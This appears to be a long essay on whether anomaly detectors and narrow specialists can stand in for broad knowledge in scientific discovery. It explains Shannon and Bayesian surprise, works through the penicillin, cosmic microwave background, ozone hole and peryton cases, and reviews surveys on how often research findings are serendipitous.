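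Users can build such knowledge into an isolation forest. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (Donhauzer, 2026) describes a version in which the user gives each feature a weight a, based on which deviations matter for the task. The algorithm then tilts its random cuts so that its sensitivity to that feature is √a. For example, weights of 1 for temperature and 0.04 for pressure give sensitivities of 1 and 0.2.

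Including every available feature with equal weight can make anomalies harder to detect, because irrelevant features add noise to the distances between records. Donhauzer notes that among many features, even giving one a larger weight may barely change the scores. A detector also can't use a feature that nobody recorded. The nurse who noticed that jaundiced infants recovered faster near a sunny window could see where the cots stood. A detector that received each infant's age, weight and recovery time, but not the position of the cot, might flag the quick recoveries but couldn't connect them with the window.

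### Shannon surprise and Bayesian surprise

The density score is closely related to Shannon surprise, −log p(x). With base-2 logarithms, an event with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. Shannon surprise depends only on the event's probability, not on whether anyone learned anything from it.

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, proposed measuring how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability P(M) for each hypothesis M and revises it to P(M|D) after seeing the datum D. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of beliefs:

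S(D) = Σ P(M|D) log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)]

If the observer's beliefs stay the same, the surprise is zero, however improbable the datum was.

The standard example is the random "snow" on a faulty television, which *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) explains in detail. Static surprises a viewer when it first appears, since it means something has gone wrong. After a while the viewer finds it boring, but its Shannon surprise stays high because nobody can predict the next pattern of dots.

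For a small case, take a screen of 20 pixels, each black or white. Before the static appears, the viewer thinks there is a 1% chance of a fault. If there is a fault, all 2²⁰ patterns (about a million) are equally likely. If a programme is on, each of the patterns that actually appear is a thousand times less likely than that. Three frames of static have these effects:

| Frame | Belief in a fault afterwards | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise |
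|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 26.5 bits | 5.6 bits |
| 2 | 99.99% | 20.1 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 3 | Over 99.9999% | 20.0 bits | 0.0001 bits |

*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* connects the two columns with an identity: Shannon surprise equals Bayesian surprise plus the uncertainty that remains about the observation after the observer has updated. Of the 26.5 bits of Shannon surprise in the first frame, 5.6 reflect a change in the viewer's beliefs about the television and 20.9 are remaining uncertainty. By the third frame, almost all of the Shannon surprise is noise.

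Bayesian surprise also avoids the problem with the crystals. Recording the data differently multiplies the density under every hypothesis by the same factor, which cancels when the observer updates. However, the observer needs a list of hypotheses, and the amount of surprise depends on which hypotheses are on it.

*Novelty or Surprise?* discusses an observer with only two hypotheses, both of which make a datum very improbable. If each gives it a probability of one in a million, the observer's beliefs don't change and the Bayesian surprise is zero. Itti and Baldi call such a datum a false positive, because it doesn't help decide between the hypotheses. Dismissing it may be a serious mistake in scientific research, since a result that fits none of the existing explanations could be the start of a discovery.

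Suppose somebody thinks of a third hypothesis, gives it a probability of 0.1%, and calculates that it would make the datum 10% likely. The same datum now raises belief in the new hypothesis to 99%, and the Bayesian surprise goes from zero to 9.8 bits. The formula measures how much an observation changes belief in a given set of hypotheses, but somebody still has to supply the hypothesis, as Agre's former professor did for the unexplained protein.

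Some evidence suggests that people look at things with high Bayesian surprise. Itti and Baldi tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips, and 72% of their gaze shifts went to places more surprising than average. The measure covered simple properties such as colour and motion, not what the viewers believed about the scene. By contrast, in *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, Shannon surprise predicted people's ratings of unpredictability much better than Bayesian surprise did. But unpredictability is roughly what Shannon surprise measures, and listeners could find static unpredictable without finding it interesting. AutoDiscovery, a recent AI research system, uses Bayesian surprise to choose which hypotheses to pursue.

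### Nine discoveries among ten thousand flags

Even a good detector leaves a lot of records to check if discoveries are very rare. Suppose an archive has 10 million records, 10 of which would lead to discoveries. A detector that catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others would flag 9 useful records and about 10,000 others.

- It flags 9 of the 10 discoveries.
- It also flags 0.1% of the remaining 9,999,990 records, which is about 10,000.
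- About one flag in 1,100 is a discovery.

The detector is useful, because only one in a million of the original records was a discovery. But at ten minutes per flag, a specialist would need about 1,670 hours, or some 42 working weeks, to check every flag. Particle colliders and telescopes can produce much larger streams of data.

A stricter cut-off would shorten the list but would probably lose some of the discoveries, since the most important records aren't necessarily the most unusual. Adding another detector that uses the same features may not help much, because most of the false alarms are unusual records and another measure of unusualness will tend to flag many of them again. For half the list to be discoveries, the next filter must remove all but 9 of the 10,000 false alarms and keep all 9 discoveries.

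Besides the anomaly score, a system needs information about how the equipment fails, so that it can recognise artefacts. It also needs information about which rare things the field already understands, or it will keep presenting them. Both bodies of knowledge are large but fairly narrow, and specialists could put much of them into lists or simple programs. Many of the false alarms may also have the same few causes, such as a bad sensor, and a specialist who identifies one cause can dismiss hundreds of flags together.

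Filtering the remaining flags requires judging what each one would mean if it were real. The detector helps little here, because a high score means the record is rare in the chosen features, and a rare record may have no consequences for any theory. A specialist may be able to make that judgment alone, unless the flag's significance lies in another field.

### How much knowledge the choice of features needs

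The mathematics shows that a detector depends on background knowledge, but not that the knowledge has to be broad. A crystal grower can decide whether to record sides or volumes without knowing any astronomy. Somebody who has run an experiment for years probably knows better than a widely read outsider which measurements drift and which small deviations are worth investigating. The expert can also make these choices once and have the detector apply them to millions of records.

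This is a good defense of the substitution claim, at least for registering anomalies. It works best when a discovery shows up as an odd value in something the field already measures, and less well when the deviation is in something the expert had no reason to record, such as the position of a cot. But even a designer who knew a great deal about other fields might not have thought to record where the cots were.

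## Case histories of who noticed what, and what they had to know

Four well-documented cases show who took each of the four steps of recognition and what they had to know. The anomaly led to a discovery about nature in three cases, while in the fourth it was an artefact, and finding its cause removed a doubt about a real discovery.

| Case | Registered the anomaly | Checked for an artefact | Judged its significance | Followed it up |
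|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | Alexander Fleming | Fleming | Fleming in part; Howard Florey and Ernst Chain for its use as a drug | Florey, Chain and Norman Heatley |
| Cosmic microwave background | Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson | Penzias and Wilson | Robert Dicke's group at Princeton | Both groups, then many others |
| Antarctic ozone hole | Jonathan Shanklin; separately, NASA's software | Shanklin and his colleagues; NASA's ozone team | Joseph Farman | NASA and others |
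| Perytons, a kind of radio burst | Astronomers searching old recordings from the Parkes telescope | A later team at Parkes | The first team | The later team |

### Penicillin

In the usual story, the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming returned from his summer holiday to St Mary's Hospital in London in September 1928 and found mould on a plate of staphylococci, bacteria that commonly cause infections. He saw that the bacteria around the mould had disappeared. He gave fewer details in his 1929 paper, writing that he had left some plates on the bench and looked at them from time to time, that various organisms had contaminated them, and that the colonies around one large mould had become transparent.

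Fleming had to know what staphylococcus colonies normally look like to see this as odd, and few people knew them better than he did. In 1927 he was the obvious choice to write the staphylococcus chapter of a nine-volume reference work, according to Blake's *The Penicillin Myth* (2025). He was also interested in anything that killed bacteria. He had earlier discovered lysozyme, an enzyme in tears, mucus and egg white that breaks down the cell walls of some bacteria. Between 1922 and 1928 his team looked for it in snail slime, flowers, the eggs of dozens of fish and birds, and the tears of some fifty species from London Zoo. Fleming thought lysozyme much more important than penicillin, according to *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the Fairy Tale of Penicillin*.

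Other people had already seen moulds act against bacteria. The physicist John Tyndall described the effect in the 1870s, and in 1897 a French medical student, Ernest Duchesne, reported that a mould had protected guinea pigs from otherwise lethal bacteria, but neither observation led to a drug.

Ronald Hare, a bacteriologist in Fleming's department, later said he was in the laboratory on the day Fleming discovered penicillin. He and the others glanced at the plate, took it for another of the curiosities Fleming kept finding, and forgot about it because their own research seemed more important. Their training was similar to Fleming's, so a difference in general knowledge probably doesn't explain why only he pursued it. His long search for natural substances that destroy bacteria, a fairly narrow kind of preparation, is a better explanation.

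The clear patch on Fleming's staphylococcus plate was an artefact of contamination by a mould, and most bacteriologists would have thrown the plate away. A system that filtered out artefacts would have been right about the cause but would have missed the discovery. Fleming studied the mould instead. The first entry about it in his notebook, dated 30 October 1928, records an experiment in which he grew the mould first and then put several kinds of bacteria near it. The staphylococci could not grow close to the mould.

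Scientists have had trouble repeating the discovery as Fleming described it. Penicillin makes bacteria burst as they grow, because it stops them from rebuilding their cell walls. But a visible colony consists mostly of mature or dead cells, which penicillin doesn't affect. In 1944 Margaret Jennings spread purified penicillin over fully grown staphylococcus colonies and saw no change. W. D. Foster dropped penicillin crystals directly onto colonies in 1965 and got the same result. Growing the mould first and adding the bacteria later does produce a plate like Fleming's, but no bacteriologist would knowingly start an experiment on a mouldy plate.

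In 1970 Hare proposed that the mould and the bacteria had reached the plate at about the same time, and that cool weather then held back the bacteria. Staphylococci grow fastest at 37 °C, while the mould prefers about 25 °C and tolerates cooler conditions well. Hare put both on a plate, left it on his bench in cool weather, and by the fifth day had a result almost identical to Fleming's photograph. The method worked reliably if the temperature stayed below 20 °C for four or five days. Weather records showed that a heatwave ended on 28 July 1928, and that the temperature rose above 20 °C on only two of the next nine days, while Fleming was on holiday. Hare also had to assume that Fleming had not put the plate in an incubator.

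The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein offered another reconstruction in 1989. He was struck by the two months between Fleming's return and the first notebook entry, and suggested that Fleming had tested the mould as one more possible source of lysozyme and found a weak effect. In the October experiment Fleming then included staphylococci that lysozyme could not dissolve, and the mould stopped these too. On this account the surprise came in October, and the famous photograph shows a plate Fleming prepared later as an illustration.

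Blake thinks this is more likely than Hare's chain of coincidences. But he told a reader of Asimov Press, which published his article, that he had not been able to see Fleming's notebooks and had relied on Hare's and Root-Bernstein's accounts of them. The gap in the notebooks is also weak evidence because, as Hare observed, Fleming cared more about doing experiments than recording them.

The two accounts differ in what Fleming needed to know. In Hare's, Fleming noticed something odd on a plate meant for other work. In Root-Bernstein's, Fleming expected that a substance like lysozyme would not harm these particular staphylococci, and the experiment contradicted that expectation. A narrow predictor trained on which bacteria lysozyme dissolves could have flagged that result.

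Fleming saw only part of penicillin's significance. He recommended it for keeping unwanted bacteria out of laboratory cultures and thought it might work as an antiseptic. Doctors at the time generally believed chemical agents were too toxic to use inside the body. Fleming had little success with penicillin and lost interest, according to OpenMind.

About ten years later, Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, came across Fleming's paper while reading about antibacterial substances. In May 1940 he and Florey, a pathologist, tested penicillin on four of eight mice that had received a lethal dose of streptococci. By the next morning the four treated mice were alive and the other four were dead. Heatley's contribution was indispensable, but he was left out of the Nobel Prize, which the Linda Hall Library points out can have only three winners.

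The Oxford team needed to know how to purify an unstable substance and test it in animals. This knowledge was as specialised as Fleming's, but in a different field. So a series of specialists did work out what penicillin was good for, as the substitution claim would predict, but this took more than a decade and depended on Fleming having published a result whose main use he had not foreseen.

### The microwave background

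Penzias and Wilson, of Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, were trying to measure radio waves from the halo of gas around our galaxy, according to Physics Today's *…and to Penzias and Wilson for 3 K cosmic background* (1978). They used an antenna the company had built for satellite communication.

Radio engineers describe weak noise by the temperature of an object that would give off the same amount. With the antenna pointing straight up, Penzias and Wilson measured 6.7 kelvins (K), or degrees above absolute zero. They attributed 2.3 K to the atmosphere and 0.9 K to the antenna and the ground. They could not explain the remaining 3.5 K, give or take 1 K.

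Penzias and Wilson knew the antenna well enough to rule out the obvious sources of the noise. From behind, it picked up less than a thousandth as much radiation as an antenna that receives equally from all directions. The ground, at about 300 K, could therefore contribute no more than about 0.3 K. The noise also stayed the same in every direction and every season, so neither the Sun nor our galaxy was a likely source. They spent a year on other possible causes, including radio signals from nearby cities and the pigeons nesting in the antenna, as the Nobel Prize organisation recounts in *Speed read*. After that, they still had little idea what the noise was.

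The explanation came from Princeton, about 25 miles away. Dicke's group had worked out that a hot early universe should have left faint radiation behind, and was building an instrument to look for it. One member, Jim Peebles, had sent an unpublished paper on the subject to several experts. They included the radio astronomer Bernard Burke at MIT, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Rally ’Round the Cannon*. Penzias mentioned the noise to Burke during a phone call about something else, and Burke suggested that he contact Dicke.

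The two groups published their papers together in 1965. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Research Profile* of Wilson, Dicke's group explained how the excess temperature could be radiation left over from the early universe. Penzias and Wilson reported the measurement and referred readers to the other paper for a possible explanation. In his Nobel lecture, *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation* (1978), Wilson also treated detecting the radiation and identifying it as separate parts of the history.

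Several people had held part of the answer earlier:

- In 1941 the astronomer Andrew McKellar calculated from starlight that cyanogen molecules in space behaved as if their surroundings were at 2.3 K. A standard textbook of 1950 quoted the figure but attached little meaning to it.
- In 1948 the physicists Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted that radiation from the early universe should now have a temperature of about 5 K.
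- In 1961 Edward Ohm, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, added up the known sources of noise in a satellite receiver and got 18.9 K, give or take 3.0 K. He measured 22.2 K, give or take 2.2 K.

Ohm's unexplained 3.3 K was almost as large as the 3.5 K excess that Penzias and Wilson found. But the combined uncertainty was √(3.0² + 2.2²), or about 3.7 K, so he had no reason to think he had missed anything. Penzias and Wilson compared the sky with a reference source cooled by liquid helium, which reduced the uncertainty to 1 K. Their excess was 3.5 times the uncertainty, too large to reasonably ignore. This case fits well with Kuhn's view that precise expectations reveal anomalies.

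McKellar's temperature and the prediction by Alpher and Herman were both in print from 1948, but nobody connected them for 17 years. The field had the specialists it needed, but no one had brought the right measurement to the right theorist. Burke needed only fairly modest breadth to do this, since he understood the measurement and had heard of the theory. But Dicke's group would probably have found the radiation with its own instrument before long, so Burke's phone call may have affected who got the credit more than whether the discovery happened.

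### The Antarctic ozone hole

The ozone hole is the case that most resembles using an anomaly detector, because NASA's software flagged the crucial readings. In the popular version of the story, taught in the Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, NASA scientists instead told their computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, and so missed the low values that a British team found.

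The British measurements came from Halley Bay in Antarctica, where observers had been recording ozone since the 1950s. They used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares the strength of sunlight at different ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone is measured in Dobson units (DU). A typical amount, 300 DU, would form a layer of pure ozone 3 mm thick at ground level.

Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977 as a physics graduate with no background in meteorology. One of his jobs was to get a backlog of about ten years of ozone readings onto a computer. He told Norton (1999, *Jon Shanklin*) that he had wanted to reassure the public that spray cans were not destroying the ozone layer. He compared recent readings with old ones and found that the October values had dropped.

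Farman, a senior member of the team, knew far more about Antarctic ozone than Shanklin did and at first discounted these values. October is spring in Antarctica, when ozone varies from year to year with the timing of the warming. Earlier work at the Survey had found that ozone varied least in late summer and autumn, so an expert looking for a slow change would look in those seasons. This made sense for finding a small trend, but the actual change was large and happened in spring. Shanklin didn't know what to expect and thought this might have helped him. He kept processing the data until he could show that the decline was systematic, and in November 1984 he wrote it up for his colleagues.

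To rule out an artefact, the team had to know one instrument well. Shanklin had taken a new spectrophotometer to Halley in the Antarctic summer of 1981–82 and run it beside the old one for two weeks, and their readings agreed. Monthly tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal drift. The team also found that neither dirt, poor alignment nor a particular observer could explain the decline in spring readings.

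Farman argued that the likely cause was chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, destroying ozone in the extreme cold of the Antarctic spring. Scientists already suspected that CFCs damaged the ozone layer, but they expected the first signs to appear about 40 km up and total ozone to fall by only about 1% per decade. In UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, Shanklin recalls thinking that the decline might be peculiar to Antarctica and only of scientific interest.

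Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who worked on NASA's satellite data, write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software estimated ozone using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, whose totals ran from 200 to 650 DU. Because it could not give reliable results far outside this range, it flagged readings below 180 DU as possible errors, but it did not delete them. McPeters had already explained this in a letter published in Pukelsheim's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). The instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and some were bound to be faulty.

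In mid-1984 the team processed the readings for October 1983 and saw a sudden jump in the number of flags. The satellite was well past its design life, so the team first suspected the equipment. When the team could find no fault, it compared the readings with those from the South Pole, the only ground station in Antarctica whose data it had. The station was reporting about 300 DU, a normal value. Nobody knew yet that its staff had taken the measurements at the wrong wavelengths.

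New readings from the South Pole arrived in October 1984 and agreed with the satellite data. In December the satellite team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August. Farman, Shanklin and their colleague Brian Gardiner published their paper in May 1985, before the conference.

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, finds the popular story mostly true but wrong on one important point. The flag did keep the low values out of NASA's standard analyses, but NASA's scientists had noticed them before the British paper appeared. Farman was harsher, recalling in an interview quoted by a reader below Schmidt's article that the software had flagged about 70% of the October readings and that nobody was looking at them. But he also thought NASA knew about the low values by about January 1985. Both sides had reputations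 to protect, and they disagree about how promptly NASA looked, but they agree that it knew before May.

Schmidt blames poor communication more than the software. The archive that supplied NASA's ground data did not receive the Halley readings. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA to ask whether its satellites confirmed the low values, which he wondered if a volcanic eruption had caused. But he wrote to a centre that worked with balloons and rockets. Another centre handled the satellites, and it had not yet processed that month's data. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented low readings from another Antarctic station at a conference in 1984. According to a second reader of Schmidt's article, people there told him to check his instrument's calibration.

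The software's one real weakness as a detector was that it checked readings one at a time. Satellites had recorded values of about 200 DU over Antarctica as far back as 1970, so Bhartia and McPeters were not surprised by such a value in itself, but by the decline over many years. The software flagged a problem only when ozone fell below 180 DU in 1983, whereas Shanklin could see the decline by comparing one October with another. A detector given October averages could have found the same trend, but somebody would first have had to think of supplying them.

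The case gives some support to the version of the substitution claim in which detectors work with human specialists. The software registered the anomaly, and the specialists eventually confirmed it was real, only months behind the British team. Much of the delay came from one bad reference measurement. However, the software did not explain the loss, and Farman's team was the first to suggest why it happened only in spring.

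### Perytons

In 2007 Duncan Lorimer and colleagues reported a single bright radio burst in old recordings from the Parkes telescope in Australia. The burst's lower frequencies had arrived later than its higher ones. Charged particles in space cause such a delay, which is inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. Across the range that the telescope recorded, the delay was 0.355 seconds, more than the particles in our own galaxy could explain, so they thought the burst had come from far outside it.

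Burke-Spolaor, Bailes and colleagues searched 1,078 hours of other recordings for similar bursts and found 16 (*Radio Bursts with Extragalactic Spectral Characteristics Show Terrestrial Origins*, 2010). Their delays clustered around 0.36 seconds, almost the same as for Lorimer's burst. But these bursts appeared in all 13 of the telescope's receivers at once, whereas a source at a single point in the sky could appear at similar strength in no more than three. They also occurred only in daylight. The team concluded that the bursts came from Earth and named them perytons. They saw at once that the perytons cast doubt on Lorimer's burst, and they needed to know only radio astronomy to see this.

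The team was wrong about where on Earth the perytons came from. Each one had an uneven pattern that looked the same in all 13 receivers, and the team assumed that reflections of the signal had caused it. Under that assumption, the distance d to the source had to satisfy

d > 2π(s₀f)² / (cΔf)

where s₀ is the distance over which the pattern stayed the same (at least 1 m), f is the observing frequency (1,374 MHz), c is the speed of light and Δf is the width of the features in the pattern (about 10 MHz). This gives about 4 km, well outside the observatory grounds. The team therefore argued against faulty equipment on the site and considered processes in the atmosphere, such as lightning. Other suggestions included meteors and passing aircraft, according to *Fast Radio Bursts* (2018).

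Researchers found the source after the observatory installed a radio interference monitor in December 2014. *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (Petroff, Keane and colleagues, 2015) reports three perytons in one week in January 2015. Each coincided with a signal at 2.3 to 2.5 GHz, a range used by microwave ovens and wireless internet equipment. The team heated mugs of water in the observatory's microwave ovens while the telescope was recording. The first round of tests produced one peryton of doubtful origin, and the second produced none.

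The next day the team discussed how the ovens work with J. Benford, co-author of a book on high-power microwaves. Four days later, on 17 March, they repeated the test but stopped the ovens by opening the door before the time was up. The oven in the staff kitchen produced three perytons, exactly when the door opened. That oven stood about 100 metres from the telescope, so the earlier assumption about reflections was presumably wrong.

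On 23 June 1998 the telescope picked up 16 perytons in seven minutes, and about half of the gaps between them were close to 22 seconds. According to its service manual, the kitchen oven switches on and off in a 22-second cycle at reduced power, which helped to explain the spacing. However, Petroff and colleagues could not reproduce such a series with the door closed, and could only guess that something, perhaps a piece of foil caught in the door, had let the radiation out.

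Once they knew the source, they could show that it had not produced Lorimer's burst. The burst had arrived at 5:50 in the morning, when the dish blocked the line from the kitchen oven to the receiver. It had also been strong in only three receivers, as a signal from the sky should be. Astronomers now call such signals fast radio bursts.

Perytons are good evidence that almost any knowledge may help in ruling out an artefact. They were most common around lunchtime, and explaining them required knowing that people in a hurry open the microwave before it has finished, which astronomy could not have taught. But two narrow methods also helped a great deal. Pulsar searches already screened out local signals by the number of receivers that detected them, which requires no knowledge of ovens, and the interference monitor identified the right range of frequencies. The astronomers themselves supplied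 the everyday knowledge, so the case is mainly evidence against the version of the substitution claim in which narrow tools are combined only with other narrow tools.

Screening signals by how many receivers detected them would also have hidden the perytons. Burke-Spolaor and colleagues credited the discovery mainly to inspecting each candidate by eye, and suspected that automatic filters might have removed similar signals at other observatories. Deleting the perytons would have spared astronomers several years of doubt about Lorimer's burst, but they would not have learned how closely signals from a microwave oven can resemble such a burst.

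### How far to trust the stories

These cases show that one group can find a signal and another explain it, but not how often this happens, because famous discoveries are a biased sample. Including Ohm, McKellar, Duchesne and Chubachi, who each recorded something important and got little further with it, doesn't correct the bias. They are well known mainly because other people later made the discoveries, which gave historians a reason to look for forerunners. If no one had ever identified the microwave background, Ohm's extra 3.3 K would still look like ordinary measurement error.

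Scientists also tidy their own accounts. Root-Bernstein pointed out that they seldom report events in order, and that a paper about a search for lysozyme that unexpectedly turned up something else would have been hard to follow. In the usual version of the discovery of insulin, Frederick Banting and Charles Best kept diabetic dogs alive with extracts of pancreas. According to the London Review of Books' *Alexander Fleming*, the historian Michael Bliss found that the dogs probably survived because Banting had not completely removed their pancreases, and that the published results did not match the notebooks.

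Memories fade as well. Fleming admitted in 1944 that it was hard to say, after fifteen years, what he had been thinking. He said in one speech in 1946 that he didn't know where the mould had come from, and in another that it had dropped through the window. Hare thought the spore had more likely drifted up the stairs from a laboratory on the floor below, where a colleague kept a large collection of moulds. Shanklin, interviewed in 1999, could not remember which year he had first compared the old and new ozone readings.

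Some stories survive because they suit the people who tell them. The Conversation compares the story of Fleming's plate to the creation myths of other professions, which often reveal more about how members of a profession want to be seen than about what happened. The story of NASA's discarded data doesn't flatter anyone at NASA, but it serves as a simple warning about trusting computers. McPeters traced it to a colleague who had not been involved in processing the ozone data and who gave a wrong answer on a television programme. The documents support a narrower warning, that how easily a flagged reading can be confirmed depends on the measurements available to check it against.

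## Counts and observations of how often research turns on the unexpected

The more discoveries come from unexpected observations, the more a research system would lose by missing those observations. Published estimates of how common the unexpected is in research range from 8% to well over half, mostly because researchers have counted different things. Some counted single results that contradicted a prediction, some counted papers or telescope projects that departed from their original aims, and others counted whole discoveries, such as new drugs.

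### Unexpected results in three laboratories

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar attended and taped the weekly meetings of three leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. The tapes avoid much of the hindsight that distorts accounts of discovery, because they include the anomalies that led to no discovery.

Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues analysed 12 of these meetings in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004). The scientists were studying how genes control replication in bacteria, parasites and viruses, and they discussed 28 projects. A result counted as unexpected if it was inconsistent with their predictions.

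| Stage | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 417 | |
| Unexpected results | 223 | 53% |
| Followed up in further experiments | 154 | 69% |
| Turned up again | 84 | 55% |
| Then explained by theory, not by a fault in the method | 51 | 61% |

The scientists got 223 unexpected results, about eight per project. They first blamed the method, for example a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of these and offered a theoretical explanation for the other 27. Interviews after the meetings suggested that they were cautious because they knew how often experiments go wrong.

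Once an anomaly had recurred, the researchers changed their minds and preferred theoretical explanations by about three to two. Some of this shift may reflect which results they chose to follow up. Repeating an experiment also exposes a one-off mistake more easily than a fault that is present every time, such as the wrong wavelengths in the South Pole ozone readings.

Fugelsang and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with 32 students. The students read about a red pill, with or without a plausible account of how it could affect mood, and then saw the outcomes of 40 patients one at a time. Happiness was more common with the red pill than with a blue one, by 70 percentage points in the strong-evidence condition and 30 in the weak-evidence condition. The students rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the red pill caused happiness. Strong evidence raised their ratings by 2.03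 points over weak evidence when the account was plausible, but by only 1.27 when it was implausible. This difference was statistically significant after 10, 20 and 30 patients but not after 40.

Suspecting an error can also hinder discovery. Baker (1994), in *How Scientists Reason*, describes an experiment by Michael Gorman in which people had to discover a rule from feedback on their guesses. Among those told to look for evidence against their ideas, people who believed the feedback might contain errors found the rule less often, even though it never did. They dismissed some of the contrary feedback as error and spent time double-checking the rest.

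### What colleagues added, and where the 30 to 50% figure comes from

According to Dunbar and his colleague Jonathan Fugelsang, a researcher with a strange result typically first looks for an explanation close to the experiment, working alone or with one partner. If the anomaly persists, the researcher considers broader theories and may ask colleagues with different expertise.

Baker, a student of Dunbar's, coded four meetings of an immunology laboratory. The presenters reasoned more about unexpected findings than about expected ones, and the rest of the group discussed the unexpected findings at length. Both the presenters and the group proposed more new hypotheses about the unexpected findings. The counts don't measure how many hypotheses were right, but they show that the group supplied candidate explanations, which is the part of Peirce's inference that he left largely unexplained.

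However, these colleagues mostly worked in the same field. Each molecular biology laboratory had between seven and eleven postdoctoral researchers, students and technicians. One of them might know a technique or an organism that the presenter didn't, but their combined knowledge was much narrower than what Fodor had in mind when he connected botany with astronomy. The meetings fit the version of the substitution claim in which human specialists judge the anomalies, at least when one field can explain them.

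Popular accounts often credit Dunbar and Fugelsang with an estimate that 30 to 50% of all scientific discoveries are accidental. The figure probably began as a share of experimental results. In the 12 meetings, 53% of results were unexpected, slightly above the quoted range, but the scientists attributed most of these to faulty methods and proposed no new theory for them. They explained 51 repeated anomalies by theory, which is 12% of all the results, and many of those explanations may have been revisions too minor for historians to call discoveries.

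### Papers that answered a question nobody had asked

The largest survey, reported in *Knowledge creation process in science* (Nagaoka, Igami and colleagues, 2011), took place in Japan and the United States between 2009 and 2011. About 2,100 scientists in Japan and 2,300 in the United States responded, roughly a quarter of those approached. Each answered questions about one paper published between 2001 and 2006. About a third of the papers were among the 1% most cited in their fields, and the researchers chose the others at random.

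They asked whether the research had "found the answers to questions not originally posed", and counted a yes as serendipity. This definition doesn't require an accident. Louis Pasteur's work on bacteria, which grew out of the French wine industry's problems, would count, although his research was deliberate.

| Country | Highly cited papers | Other papers | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 49% | 42% | The paper's main result |
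| Japan | 75% | 65% | Any result of the paper |

When a follow-up survey in Japan counted only main results that the scientists had recognised as serendipitous during the research, the share dropped to 40%. This is close to the American figure, so Japanese scientists were not necessarily luckier than American ones.

In *Management of Science, Serendipity, and Research Performance*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2015, Murayama, Nirei and Shimizu pooled the two countries and reported that about 55% of scientists had obtained their main finding through serendipity. But weighting the national figures in the table by each country's share of the sample also gives almost exactly 55%, so the pooled figure seems to include Japanese papers in which only a side result was serendipitous. For main results alone, a better estimate is between 40% and 49%.

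Even these papers may not have involved an anomaly. Computer scientists reported serendipity most often, at about 61%, and many of them have no instrument that could produce a strange reading. A researcher can also reach a new question by following an argument.

Within the same survey, the frequency depends heavily on how large a departure from expectations has to be to count. Both the main result and the course of the research matched expectations for 11% of highly cited papers in Japan and 14% in the United States, so nearly nine in ten involved some departure. But only 6% in Japan and 7% in the United States came from research that had gone "quite" differently from the plan.

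Campanario found a much lower figure when he looked at the 400 most-cited papers in the recent history of science. He found 205 commentaries in which authors looked back on these papers, and 17 of them (8.3%) mentioned some kind of serendipity. Only five of the original papers explained or hinted at how the serendipitous discovery had happened, which fits Root-Bernstein's complaint that scientists seldom report events in order.

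Campanario's 8.3% is probably too low, because he counted only what authors chose to mention, and an author asked to explain why a paper became famous may have no reason to bring up an accident. The survey's figures may be too high, because the scientists were asked directly and it's easy to say yes when that makes you look flexible. Ross and colleagues also cite a rate of 17% from a 2016 survey of more than 3,000 researchers.

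It is less clear whether serendipitous papers are better. Murayama and colleagues found no significant link between serendipity and citations after allowing for funding, project size and other differences. They then tried instrumental variables, a method that requires a factor that makes serendipity more likely but affects citations in no other way. They used two kinds of conversation that scientists had rated as very important: those with people who had different skills, and those with visiting or postdoctoral researchers.

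This time serendipity appeared to make a paper's citations about four times as numerous, although the uncertainty ranged from 1.2 to 14 times. The result assumes that talking to such people improves a paper only by making serendipity more likely. That is hard to believe, because a colleague with different skills could also improve the statistics or catch a mistake. A simpler finding is more useful here: scientists who valued such conversations reported serendipity more often. This suggests that access to other people's knowledge helps, but it doesn't show whether it helps scientists notice, explain or pursue the unexpected.

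Scientists who also managed their projects reported serendipity more often, though this difference shrank as projects grew. Murayama and colleagues think that a separate manager is more likely to hold a team to its original plan. If so, teams with a separate manager are less likely to take the fourth step of recognition, following up, and broader knowledge would not change that.

### Unplanned discoveries in astronomy and medicine

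Researchers can compare a telescope's discoveries with the plan in its funding proposal. Norris (2016) did this for the Hubble Space Telescope in *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data*, using National Geographic magazine's list of Hubble's ten greatest discoveries, which he admits is subjective.

- One discovery, a better measurement of how fast the universe is expanding, came from a key project in the proposal.
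- Individual astronomers had planned four others, including measurements of the masses of very large black holes.
- Nobody had planned the remaining five. These include dark energy, the only one of the ten to win a Nobel Prize.

So 90% of the list lay outside the key projects, but only 50% was unplanned. Even the unplanned items were of different kinds. Dark energy fits Merton's pattern well, because astronomers measuring distant exploding stars expected to find the expansion of the universe slowing down and found it speeding up. The Hubble deep fields, long exposures of small patches of sky, were absent from the proposal, but astronomers later took them deliberately to explore the early universe. The comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 could not have been in the proposal because nobody had discovered it yet, but astronomers then knew in advance that it would hit Jupiter and pointed the telescope there.

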